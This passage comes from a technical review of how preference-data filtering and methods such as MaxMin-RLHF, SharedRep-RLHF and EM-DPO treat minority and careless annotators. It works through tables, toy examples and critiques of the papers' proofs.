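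To find out why the difficult pairs do harm, Gao and colleagues also flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of the Argilla pairs. This did not help, and they concluded that wrong labels are not the main cause. But flipping could fail to help even if many of the labels were wrong. If a quarter were wrong, flipping all of them would correct that quarter and make the other three quarters wrong.

The researchers favour the explanation that the difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters did best when trained on about the easiest 64%, 71% and 81% of the pairs, respectively. Extra capacity can help a model learn harder arithmetic but not identify who is choosing, so this trend suggests that at least some of the pairs were difficult for reasons other than conflicting tastes.

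### Training on the hardest tenth

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend almost the opposite. They score each pair by its implicit reward margin under a preference-trained Llama 3 model, keep the 10% with the smallest margins, and train a different model on only those pairs.

They argue that pairs with margins near zero teach the model most, because the weight σ(−m) is largest when the margin m is zero. This is true only if no margin is negative, since their equations show that the weight rises towards 1 as the margin falls below zero. They describe negative margins as undesirable because the model then ranks the pair in the wrong order. But their method sorts pairs by signed margin, so it selects those with the most negative margins first.

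The whole selection may consist of such pairs. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used an independent reward model to check four widely used general datasets, including UltraFeedback. The model disagreed with the recorded choice on 20% to 30% of pairs. If Qi and colleagues' scoring model disagrees with the recorded choice on even 10% of pairs, it wrongly ranks every pair they keep.

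The selected tenth still worked fairly well. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO training:

| Dataset | Selected tenth | Random tenth | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The selected tenth beat a random tenth by about one point on each dataset. On Skywork, a random tenth also beat the full dataset, so part of the selected tenth's advantage over the full dataset came from using less data. When Qi and colleagues trained reward models instead, the selected tenth beat the full dataset on SHP but not on the other three.

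This method would fail badly on the constructed dataset where a fifth of the items are divisive. The hardest tenth would all be B labels on items where almost everyone prefers A, and a model trained on them would learn to rank those pairs backwards. Qi and colleagues' models did not get worse, so many of the pairs that their scoring model ranked wrongly probably had sensible labels. The constructed dataset assumes that the scorer's win rates are correct, whereas a real scorer makes mistakes.

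However, there are signs of bad labels among the very hardest pairs. On SHP, a reward model trained on the hardest 5% was only 62.8% accurate on a standard test, compared with 70.6% for one trained on the hardest 10%. A lack of data is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and a model trained on a random sample of only 6,100 UltraFeedback pairs was 70.2% accurate.

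### Imitating the chosen response

Pang and colleagues agree that difficult pairs do harm under DPO, but they don't think developers should discard them. Language models scored each response in UltraFeedback, and Pang and colleagues call a pair difficult when its two scores are close. They trained Llama 3 8B on three sets of 5,000 pairs, and its win rates fell as the score gap narrowed.

Their explanation is that DPO rewards only the difference between two responses. When the responses are very similar, training can lower the probability of both, including the chosen one. Their method, MixDPO, therefore uses DPO for pairs with a clear gap and supervised fine-tuning for the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the chosen response and ignores the rejected one.

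With Llama 3 8B, MixDPO had a length-controlled win rate of 14.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.4% for DPO and 8.9% for Selective DPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts, MixDPO scored 16.6%, below DPO's 20.4% and Selective DPO's 20.5%. Its performance also depends heavily on how many pairs count as difficult. When Pang and colleagues used imitation for about 30,700 pairs, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 dropped to 3.8%.

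### What each study means by "difficult"

The three groups of researchers are partly talking about different pairs.

| Researchers | A difficult pair has | Who or what scores it | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | A high DPO loss | Copies of the model to be trained | Drop it |
| Qi and colleagues | A low or negative implicit margin | A different model with preference training | Train on it alone |
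| Pang and colleagues | Two similar ratings | The language models that rated the responses | Imitate the chosen response |

Pang and colleagues' definition differs from the others because it uses the gap between the two responses' ratings. This gap can't be negative, because the chosen response is defined as the one with the higher rating. A pair with a large gap can still have a high loss. Gao and colleagues compared rating gaps across easy, medium and difficult pairs and found that they overlapped heavily. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, likewise found only a weak correlation between implicit margins and the margins that a separate reward model gives. Some pairs with high implicit margins had strongly negative external ones. The advice to imitate pairs with similar ratings therefore doesn't contradict the advice to drop pairs with a high loss.

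The findings of Gao and colleagues and Qi and colleagues are harder to reconcile. The DPO loss is −log σ(m), which rises as the signed margin m falls, so sorting pairs by highest loss or by lowest signed margin gives the same order if the same model scores them. The two groups used different models, but this may not matter much. Deng and colleagues found a strong correlation between the implicit margins of Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and Qi and colleagues got similar results with three different scoring models. The two methods probably mark many of the same pairs as difficult, but one drops those pairs and the other trains only on them.

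Both results could still be right, because the experiments tested different choices. Gao and colleagues never trained on the hardest tenth of pairs alone, and Qi and colleagues never dropped that tenth. Qi and colleagues' method did beat a baseline that they attribute to Gao and colleagues. But they describe that baseline as choosing pairs by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, which isn't how Selective DPO works. They also kept only 10% of the pairs, and Gao and colleagues had already found that keeping too few easy pairs gives poor results.

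*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of margin. Its metric measures how far the language model's implicit margin falls short of the margin from an external reward model. A pair scores highly when the reward model clearly favours the labelled response but the language model has not yet learned that preference. This should separate useful difficult pairs from mislabelled ones if the reward model correctly predicts what people want. However, a reward model fitted to pooled data would usually reject a minority's labels as well as mistaken ones.

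### Minority margins during training

On any pair, a label for A and a label for B have opposite margins, m and −m. As a model learns the majority's choice, its loss on the minority's choice must rise. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) observed this pattern during DPO training in *No Preference Left Behind*. They used GPT-3.5 to turn the possible answers to survey questions about world affairs into short dialogues. They then built comparisons in which each opinion was preferred as often as survey respondents in the United States, Pakistan or South Africa had held it.

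Yao and colleagues trained two small models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, and tracked the margins on test comparisons. The margins grew when the preferred response expressed the most common opinion, but stayed negative and kept falling when it expressed the least common one. The models' answers also moved away from those of the survey respondents. On the American questions, the Jensen–Shannon distance between Pythia's answers and the respondents' answers, which is zero when the two distributions match, rose from 0.12 before DPO to 0.35 after it.

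Their alternative, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), makes the model state an opinion before it writes a response. Training matches the frequency of each opinion to its frequency in the survey, and compares responses only once the opinion is given. With GDPO, the margins grew for both the most and the least common opinions, and Pythia's distance fell to 0.07. But GDPO requires a record of the opinion behind each response, and Yao and colleagues note that many real preference datasets lack one.

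A comparison whose margin is negative and falling is extremely difficult by Gao and colleagues' measure, because its validation loss is high and the model never reaches a step after which the margin stays above 0.4. A minority's distinctive choices would therefore probably be among the first pairs removed by a filter that drops the most difficult ones.

This harm to minorities is an inference, because none of these researchers used annotator identities or checked whose comparisons a filter removed. Yao and colleagues tested no filter, and they tracked opinions rather than people, so the same person could hold a common opinion on one question and a rare one on another. Gao and colleagues and Pang and colleagues had no human annotators to check, because language models produced the ratings behind the labels in UltraFeedback and the Argilla mixture. Qi and colleagues used human choices in SHP,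 but analysed their selected pairs only for length and for overlap with other methods' selections. Djuhera and colleagues sorted comparisons by features such as task, difficulty and quality, but not by annotator.

Gao and colleagues show in their appendices that a difficulty filter can remove one kind of content more than others. Mathematical questions were common among the harder pairs. Mistral scored 14.5% on a test of school mathematics after training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, compared with 30.4% after ordinary DPO. With the easiest 60%, it scored 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the missing pairs and part to answers in the wrong format.

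The example pairs that Gao and colleagues print also seem to reflect opposite tastes. In the easiest pairs, the preferred answer is short and plain, and the rejected one is chatty and full of giggles and exclamation marks. In two of the hardest, the preferred answer is the long or chatty one. One of these two prompts is a multiple-choice question, and the rejected answer is "Yes." Gao and colleagues think the labels on these hard pairs are probably wrong, which is plausible because the prompts call for something specific. But a person who enjoyed chatty answers would have given the same labels.

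In the constructed dataset, when a fifth of the items are divisive, dropping the hardest half removes all 1,560 B labels, including the 180 that express the minority's distinctive taste. It also removes the 1,560 A labels on divisive items, because the model gives those a lower probability than other A labels. Only A labels on uncontroversial items remain, so the model learns nothing directly about the divisive ones. It will rank the responses in those by what it learned from the rest, such as a general preference for short replies.

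When every item is divisive, the same filter leaves 5,000 A labels and no B labels. The data now look unanimous, so DPO keeps increasing the margin past 1.27 for as long as training continues.

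## Sixty simulated users sorted into two groups: MaxMin-RLHF

If a dataset has annotator identifiers, a method can group people instead of filtering single comparisons. MaxMin-RLHF, proposed by Chakraborty and colleagues, sorts users into a fixed number of groups and fits a reward model to each. It then trains a single language model to raise the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest.

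### Sorting users by their answers

The method has to be told how many groups to look for, but not who belongs to which. It starts with one reward model per group. These models must differ from each other, or every user would fit all of them equally well. It then repeats two steps until the groups stop changing:

1. Assign each user to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that user's choices together. For model u, this probability is the product of σ(r_u(chosen) − r_u(rejected)) over the user's comparisons.
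2. Refit each reward model by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss on its own users' comparisons.

This is a form of expectation–maximisation (EM), an algorithm that alternates between assigning users to groups and refitting one model per group.

Suppose four users each choose between a short and a long reply ten times. A reward model then needs only one number, the probability of choosing the long reply. Model 1 starts at 40% and model 2 at 70%. User D chooses at random.

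| User | Long replies chosen | Probability under model 1 | Probability under model 2 | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 10 | 0.0040 | 0.000014 | Model 1 |
| B | 2 of 10 | 0.0027 | 0.000032 | Model 1 |
| C | 9 of 10 | 0.00016 | 0.012 | Model 2 |
| D | 5 of 10 | 0.00080 | 0.00041 | Model 1 |

For user C, for example, model 2 gives 0.7⁹ × 0.3 = 0.012. In the second step, model 1 moves to the average of A, B and D, which is 8 long replies out of 30, or 27%, and model 2 moves to C's 90%. Another round changes nothing, so the algorithm stops.

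The algorithm has separated the two tastes, but it has also grouped D, the random clicker, with the people who like short replies. Without D, model 1 would be at 15%. D's group depends on the starting values. If the models start at 30% and 60%, D joins C instead, and the algorithm stops with the models at 15% and 70%. The two results fit the data almost equally well, since their overall probabilities differ by about 2%.

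MaxMin-RLHF assigns each user wholly to one group and ignores group sizes, whereas textbook EM would treat D as a partial member of both groups and take their sizes into account. With a third model, D could have a separate group, but the algorithm could not detect that this group has no preference to protect.

### Training for the lowest reward

The second stage tunes the language model π. As in ordinary RLHF, a penalty β limits how far it moves from the reference model π_ref, but the reward is now the lowest of the groups' average rewards:

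maximise over π: min over u of avg(r_u(x, y)) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In each round, the algorithm scores the language model's current responses with every group's reward model, finds the group with the lowest average, and takes one training step to raise that group's reward. If another group then has the lowest average, training switches to that group. Chakraborty and colleagues take this rule from egalitarian social choice theory, in which a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible.

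### How far one reward model misses a group

Their case for separate reward models rests on their lower bound on the distance between the pooled model's parameters φ* and the parameters φ_u that suit group u:

‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η(u)) / 4D

The bound rises as a group's share η(u) shrinks or its choices get more distinctive (a larger ε). D is again the limit on the size of the features.

The proof is short for two groups. In the egg example, the pooled prediction of 74% is 64 points from the minority's 10% and 16 points from the majority's 90%. Each gap is (1 − η(u)) times the 80 points between the groups. Because the model's features are bounded, a given change in its parameters can change its predictions only by a limited amount, so a gap in predictions implies a gap in parameters. The formula uses 4D as the limit on this rate of change, which is looser than necessary. The slope of the logistic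 function is never above a quarter, so D/2 would be enough, and the bound could be eight times as high.

With more groups, ε compares a group's distance from some other group with the next-largest distance from that other group, so the bound applies only to groups at the extremes. If length-pickers answer exactly like the minority, ε is zero and the bound disappears.

Chakraborty and colleagues extend the result from the reward model to the finished language model, but they seem to have dropped a square. Their proof squares the parameter gap, which should give ε²(1 − η(u))², but the theorem has ε(1 − η(u)). Since both factors are at most 1, the printed bound is larger than the proof supports. The general conclusion that small, distinctive groups lose most doesn't depend on the square.

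To test this, MaxMin-RLHF used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators, one preferring answers that a primary-school pupil could follow and the other preferring answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. It then trained a single reward model on each of several mixtures of the two groups' preferences. The last column of the table below averages the accuracies for the two groups, weighted by each group's share of the training mixture.

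| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Plain average | Average at the training ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% | 68.9% |

Minority accuracy falls from 70.4% to 42.0%, which is worse than guessing. Most of the drop occurs by the time the majority is twice the size of the minority. A developer who tested the 10:1 model on data with the same mixture would see 68.9% accuracy, about the same as with equal groups, and would not notice the problem.

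### What the simulated users showed

For the clustering test, Chakraborty and colleagues built three datasets, each with two groups of simulated users who had opposite instructions. One dataset used the pair above, another contrasted concise answers with highly informative ones, and the third contrasted friendly answers with unfriendly ones. Each group had 30 users for training and 10 for testing. The algorithm sorted the 60 training users into two groups, and after the fourth iteration every user was in the correct one. They report similar results on all three datasets.

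This shows that the procedure works when its assumptions hold, but the test was easy. The two groups were equal in size, and the algorithm was given the number of groups. All the users in a group were the same language model following the same instruction, so they probably differed much less than real people who share a taste. No user was designed to answer carelessly. Chakraborty and colleagues also don't report how many comparisons each user made, although this largely determines how easy users are to sort.

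They then trained Tulu2-7B, an open chat model, and asked GPT-4 to compare its answers to 50 prompts with those of the untrained version. GPT-4 judged each answer by the instructions of one group at a time. These are the win rates for MaxMin-RLHF and for ordinary training with a single reward model:

| What the group wants | MaxMin-RLHF | Single model, 1:1 | Single model, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
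| Simple answers | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| Expert answers (minority) | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Concise answers | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Informative answers (minority) | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Friendly answers | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Unfriendly answers (minority) | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF beats the 10:1 model by 10 to 15 points for the three minority groups. But the only clustering the paper describes used equal groups, so the 1:1 model is the fairer comparison. Against that model, the same three groups gain 8.0, 2.0 and 2.9 points. With 50 prompts, the standard error of a single win rate is about 7 points, so any one of these gains could be chance. All six groups did better under MaxMin-RLHF than under the 1:1 model, which is mild evidence of a real improvement.

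A smaller experiment used GPT-2 to write film reviews. A simulated majority of 80% preferred positive reviews, and a minority of 20% preferred short ones. With a single reward model, GPT-2 learned to write positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. With MaxMin-RLHF, its reviews were both positive and short.

The majority was indifferent to length and the minority to sentiment, so one short, positive review could please both groups. Serving two groups who want opposite things would be harder. The minority's labels came from a rule that always chose the shorter response, and someone who clicked the shorter response to save reading would produce the same labels. Similarly, the length-pickers in the constructed dataset are indistinguishable from people who like long replies.

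### Rewards without a common zero

The minimum rule compares one group's average reward with another's, but preference comparisons don't put the two groups' rewards on a common scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reward models learn only from differences between rewards, so a raw score is not an absolute measure of utility. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that DPO's implicit rewards match the true utilities only up to a constant that can differ between prompts.

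Suppose the majority's model gives A a score of 1.1 and B a score of −1.1, and the minority's model does the reverse. A language model that always returns A earns 1.1 from the majority and −1.1 from the minority, so the rule trains it for the minority. Adding 3 to every score in the minority's model leaves that model's predictions unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. But it raises the minority's reward to 1.9, so the rule trains for the majority instead. The published algorithm has no step that removes such constants, so they could affect which group it trains for.

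One remedy is to measure each group's gain over the reference model's responses, so that every group starts at zero. The gains still lack a common unit, because the Bradley–Terry model treats consistency as strength of preference. A person who clicks at random half the time has a score gap of 0.85, compared with 2.2 for a careful person with the same taste. If both get their favourite every time, the less consistent person still appears to gain less. The minimum rule will therefore tend to favour inconsistent groups, whether or not they are badly served.

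### Careless users under the minimum rule

The constructed dataset shows how much this can matter. The version used here has 80 majority members, 10 minority members and 10 random clickers, and a fifth of its items are divisive. The calculation assumes that each reward model can fit the divisive items and the others separately, that the reference model returns A and B equally often, and that rewards are gains over that reference. The table gives the best solution under the minimum rule when the penalty β is small. A higher log-likelihood means the reward models fit the comparisons better.

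| Groups with their own reward model | Log-likelihood | How often it returns A on divisive items | How often it returns A on other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority / minority and careless | −3,822 | 0% | 100% |
| Majority and minority / careless | −3,906 | 50% | 50% |
| Majority and careless / minority | −4,041 | 71% | 100% |
| Majority / minority / careless | −3,619 | 50% | 50% |

With two reward models, all three ways of dividing the users are stable. Once the algorithm reaches one, no user fits the other model better, so the algorithm stops. The division it reaches depends on the starting values.

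The best-fitting split into two groups puts the minority and the clickers together. Their shared model still ranks the responses as the minority would, but the clickers shrink the gap between the responses' scores from 2.2 to 0.85. This makes the group's gain look smaller than the majority's even when the minority gets everything it wants. The rule therefore gives the minority its favourite on every divisive item, and the majority, which is eight times as large, loses an average of 0.44 points per item. Without the clickers, the rule would have split the divisive items evenly.

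The result is worse when the clickers have their own reward model. That model scores all responses the same, so the clickers' gain is zero whatever the language model does. The lowest gain therefore can't rise above zero, and any move away from the reference model is penalised. The best solution is therefore the reference model itself, which returns A and B at random. This happens in the last row even though the algorithm has identified all three kinds of annotator perfectly. Everyone with a preference loses an average of 1.1 points per item, as they did under CVaR.

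A real reward model for random clickers would not be perfectly flat, because it would fit some chance patterns in their answers, and training might then follow those patterns. Comparing groups by regret, which is how far each group falls short of what its own best model would give it, would avoid this problem because random clickers' regret is always zero. But a developer who keeps the minimum rule has to remove careless users first, and clustering alone doesn't show which group they are in.

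People can also exploit such a rule on purpose. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) lists MaxMin-RLHF among the methods that are not strategyproof, meaning that someone can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. The paper's own method aims for the highest average reward and uses the median of the annotators' reward parameters. A median would limit the influence of a few careless users, but for the same reason it would also limit that of a small minority.

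A rule can also compromise between the average and the minimum. *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats the minimum rule as the limiting case of a family of rules for combining rewards. A less extreme rule in that family would presumably give one badly estimated group less control over training.

### When the worst-off group is small

Even with careful annotators and correct groups, MaxMin-RLHF has trouble with small minorities because it fits each group's reward model only to that group's comparisons. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. The minority's scores fell as its share of the data shrank, and MaxMin-RLHF came close to treating the groups equally only when that share was about 20%. In theory, a reward model's error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, so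 a model fitted to 1% of the data has about ten times the error of one fitted to all of it.

Their remedy, SharedRep-RLHF, assumes that the groups have some tastes in common. It writes each group's reward parameters as

θ_u = B w_u

The columns of the matrix B represent K shared traits, such as a liking for short answers, and the weights w_u describe how much each trait matters to group u. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. Everyone's comparisons help estimate B, so a small group's own data are needed mainly to estimate its weights. In the neural network, this structure adds one shared layer before the groups' separate outputs.

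For SharedRep-RLHF, Mukherjee and colleagues assume that the developer knows which group every annotator belongs to, and they assign the groups in advance in their experiments. A footnote suggests using the clustering from MaxMin-RLHF when the groups are unknown, but they don't test this combination. It would be most likely to fail on small groups, because the clustering has to fit separate models before it can determine whose data to share.

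The theory is also weaker than presented. The main error bound shrinks as the total number of comparisons, N, grows, no matter how few come from the group in question. This can't be right in general, because a group that supplied no comparisons could have any weights. The proof appears to treat each group's error as if all N comparisons had tested it. Sharing should still help, because a few weights are easier to estimate than a full set of parameters, but each group needs some data of its own.

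The theorem that SharedRep-RLHF outperforms MaxMin-RLHF has a different problem. It assumes that every model considered clearly distinguishes the responses to at least one prompt. But the paper's set of models includes one with all parameters at zero, which scores every response the same, as the ideal model of a user who clicks at random would. The guaranteed advantage is then zero or less.

Their sample-size result gives a number of comparisons that is enough to get within a chosen error of the best possible minimum reward. Part of that number is the usual requirement for learning rewards accurately. The rest is needed to identify the worst-off group, and it grows roughly as 1/Δ⁴, so halving Δ multiplies it by about 16. Δ measures how much the worst-off group differs from the next candidate in the entropy, or spread, of the responses that each group's ideal language model would give.

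This part relies on a lemma that the group with the lowest reward has the highest entropy. The lemma can't hold for arbitrary reward scales, because adding a constant to a group's rewards changes its average reward but not its entropy. If the scales were fixed so that the lemma held, it would cause a problem in a dataset with careless users. Users who click at random have the highest possible entropy when the reference model spreads its responses evenly, so they would always count as the worst-off group.

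The experiments give better support for sharing. In a new film-review test, the majority wanted short reviews, and the minority wanted reviews that were positive and, to a lesser extent, short. In a test with school mathematics problems, both groups gave some weight to correctness, but the majority mostly wanted short answers and the minority mostly wanted step-by-step Socratic explanations. The table gives the minority's average score. A model trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics.

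| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

On reviews, SharedRep-RLHF did better than MaxMin-RLHF at every minority share, and the majority's scores rose too. On mathematics, it did better for minorities of up to 10%, but MaxMin-RLHF did better at 15% and 20%. This is plausible, because a larger group has enough data to train its own model, and sharing a layer may then restrict that model. But the mathematics scores don't change steadily with the minority's share. MaxMin-RLHF did worse with 5% than with 1%, and SharedRep-RLHF did worse with 20% than with 1%, so part of the pattern may come from differences between training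 runs.

In a third test, with chatbot dialogues, the majority scored lower than the minority. At a minority share of 1%, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's average score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. Mukherjee and colleagues emphasise the minority's improvement, but by the minimum rule, which counts only the worst-off group's score, SharedRep-RLHF did worse than MaxMin-RLHF.

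## What two-way comparisons cannot reveal about hidden groups

MaxMin-RLHF groups people using several answers from each person. When a dataset has only one answer per person, or doesn't record who gave each answer, an analyst can use only win rates, and very different populations can produce the same win rates.

### A second answer from the same person

Suppose 1,000 people each choose once between a short reply A and a long reply B, and A wins 700 times. Perhaps 700 of them firmly prefer A and 300 firmly prefer B. Perhaps each person would choose A 70% of the time. Or perhaps 400 always choose A and the other 600 click at random. Asking the same people again could distinguish these cases, but asking more people once each could not, because A wins 70% of the time in all three.

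| Population | A twice | One of each | B twice | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% prefer A, 30% prefer B | 70% | 0% | 30% | 0.84 |
| Everyone chooses A with probability 0.7 | 49% | 42% | 9% | 0 |
| 40% prefer A, 60% click at random | 55% | 30% | 15% | 0.24 |

The last column is a measure of persistent disagreement from Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* Count each A as +1 and each B as −1, and let Y₁ and Y₂ be one person's two answers. Then

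τ = avg(Y₁ × Y₂) − (avg Y)²

This is the variance between people in their average answer, so it excludes randomness within a person. It equals twice the gap between how often two different people disagree (42% in every row) and how often one person gives two different answers (0%, 42% and 30%).

Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous choices determine the win rate and nothing else about the disagreement. With a win rate of 70%, τ could be anything from 0 to 0.84. If two populations have the same win rates, any test on anonymous data will be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

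A high τ doesn't prove that people have different tastes. Saravanan and colleagues warn that it may reflect some other lasting difference between annotators, such as how they interpret the task. Persistent carelessness can also raise τ, which is why it is 0.24 in the third row even though nobody there prefers B.

The repeated answers allow a simple check for random clicking. If nobody prefers B, everyone chooses it at most half the time, so at most half of the people who choose B once should choose it again. On the divisive items of the constructed dataset, 52% do. This shows that somebody prefers B, but an analyst would need about 3,000 first choices of B to distinguish 52% from 50%. Annotators who always pick the longer reply would also pass this check.

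The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their tastes are fixed. Someone who remembers the first answer and repeats it will make τ too high. The formula also measures one item at a time, so many people have to answer the same question. The paper's guarantee requires about 3,800 people to answer one question twice to place τ on the correct side of a threshold 0.2 away with 95% confidence. This bound is conservative, and the simulations used at most 64 repeated answers per question.

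Those simulations also tested a "no preference" button, which reveals how many people are indifferent. With repeated answers and the button, a simple rule could reliably determine whether to treat disagreement as noise, personalise the model or ask for more information. With anonymous choices alone, it did little better than chance. The simulated people used the button honestly, but a careless annotator might never press it.

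### Opposite tastes cancel out

Asking about many different pairs doesn't always solve the problem either. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) studies users who score a response by a weighted sum of its features, such as length and friendliness. Each user has a weight vector w and chooses between two responses according to the Bradley–Terry model.

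Suppose half the users have weights w and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, −w. If the first half's score gap on some pair is t, the overall win rate is

0.5 × σ(t) + 0.5 × σ(−t) = 0.5

This holds for every pair and every w, so even one comparison from each of infinitely many users can't distinguish two opposed camps from a population that is indifferent to everything.

The same algebra applies to uneven groups. If 70% of users have weights w and 30% have −w, the win rate is 0.7σ(t) + 0.3σ(−t) = 0.4σ(t) + 0.6 × 0.5, which is also the win rate when 40% have weights w and 60% click at random. On the divisive items of the constructed dataset, the ten minority members cancel ten majority members, so 70 majority members and 30 random clickers would produce the same 78% win rate with no minority.

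A minority that shares some of the majority's tastes is not its exact opposite, so its effect doesn't cancel completely. Comparisons with finely graded differences could in principle reveal it. But the evidence would be small departures from a logistic curve, and real choices probably don't follow that curve closely enough for such departures to indicate a minority.

Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that the problem remains for any finite number of comparisons per user, but their proof covers only one comparison per user. A second answer from each user is enough to separate the populations used in the proof. They also show that many varied comparisons from one user determine that user's weights, but they consider this impractical for realistic reward models because the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of features.

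Anonymous comparisons can't reveal the average reward across user types either, according to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025).

### Choosing among three responses

Chidambaram and colleagues propose asking each person to pick a favourite from three responses. Suppose the responses are short, medium and long, and people who care about length choose the response one step closer to their taste 90% of the time. The table compares three populations.

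| Population | Short beats medium | Short beats long | Short, medium and long as favourite of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% like short replies, 30% like long ones | 66% | 70% | 63%, 10%, 27% |
| 40% like short replies, 60% click at random | 66% | 70% | 56%, 24%, 20% |
| Everyone has the same mild liking for short replies | 66% | 79% | 56%, 29%, 15% |

Comparing two replies of different lengths rules out the third population but can't separate the first two. The three-way choice does, because hardly anyone picks the medium reply when people want opposite things, whereas random clickers pick it a third of the time.

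The general theorem comes from economists' models of consumer choice, where Jeremy Fox and colleagues proved it in 2012. One choice per person from at least three options determines the whole distribution of weights, given infinitely many people. It relies on these conditions:

- Very large weights are rare enough that the distribution's averages of powers determine it.
- The features of the responses vary freely in every direction around zero.
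- People's weights are unrelated to the prompts and responses they see.
- Choices follow the multi-option version of the Bradley–Terry model.

The third condition fails when people write their own prompts, as they do in PRISM and Chatbot Arena. The fourth allows for someone who always clicks at random, because that person has weights of zero, but not for someone who always picks the first option or who reads carefully half the time. Adding a third option also doesn't separate people who just pick the longest reply from people who want long replies.

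### Partial membership

To fit the groups, Chidambaram and colleagues use EM-DPO, which gives each group its own language model and trains it with DPO. MaxMin-RLHF assigns every user wholly to one group, but EM-DPO calculates the probability that user i belongs to group k:

γ_ik = η_k × P_k(all of i's choices) / Σ_l η_l × P_l(all of i's choices)

Here η_k is the estimated share of group k, and P_k is the probability that group's model gives to those choices. User i's comparisons then count towards group k's DPO loss in proportion to γ_ik. The new η_k is the average of γ_ik over the users, and the two steps repeat.

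Partial membership can become nearly full as the algorithm runs. In the clustering example, four users chose the long reply 1, 2, 9 and 5 times out of ten. If the algorithm restarts with models at 40% and 70%, the random clicker, who chose it five times, begins as a 66% member of the group that likes short replies. That membership pulls the group's model towards the clicker's answers, which raises the next estimate of the clicker's membership. The algorithm ends with the clicker as a 99% member and the group's model at 27%, as it did with hard assignment.

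The result depends on the starting values here too, so Chidambaram and colleagues start from clusters of the texts that users preferred. They suggest demographic information as an alternative.

### Minimising the largest regret

A product usually needs one language model rather than one per group. Chidambaram and colleagues train it to minimise the largest regret, meaning a group's shortfall from the reward its own model would give it. They compute the rewards from how far the group's model has moved from the reference model:

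R_k(π) = avg over π_k of β log(π_k / π_ref) − avg over π of β log(π_k / π_ref)

The unknown constant in each prompt's reward appears in both terms and cancels, so adding 3 to every score of one group no longer changes which group the method helps.

In the first version of their paper, from 2024, Chidambaram and colleagues give an example of why regret is also a better target than the lowest reward. One user values three responses at 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and another values them at 0, 10 and 1. Maximising the lowest reward selects the third response, which gives the first user 0.01 more than the second response would, but gives the second user 9 less. Minimising the largest regret selects the second response.

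Using regret also prevents random clickers from controlling the result, because their regret is always zero. Suppose the algorithm has separated the majority, minority and clickers in the constructed dataset where a fifth of the items are divisive. The shared model then always returns A where the majority and minority agree, and splits the divisive items evenly. The majority and the minority each lose an average of 0.22 points per item, compared with 1.1 under the minimum-reward rule.

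But if the algorithm puts the clickers in the minority's group, the clickers make that group's regret look small, and the shared model returns the majority's favourite on 72% of divisive items. With the same groups, the minimum-reward rule makes the opposite error and gives the minority its favourite every time.

### How well the groups were recovered

The first version of the paper tests EM-DPO on 200 simulated annotators, who each made ten comparisons. The annotators belonged to three groups, and each group had a different favourite among three responses. EM-DPO exactly recovered the groups' actual shares of 53.5%, 33.5% and 13%. The final model gave all three groups equal regret, while ordinary DPO served only the largest.

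This was an easy test, because the annotators hardly ever made mistakes. Their favourite was worth 15 points more than the alternatives on average, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01. The paper assumes that annotators report their preferences honestly, and neither version includes a test with careless annotators.

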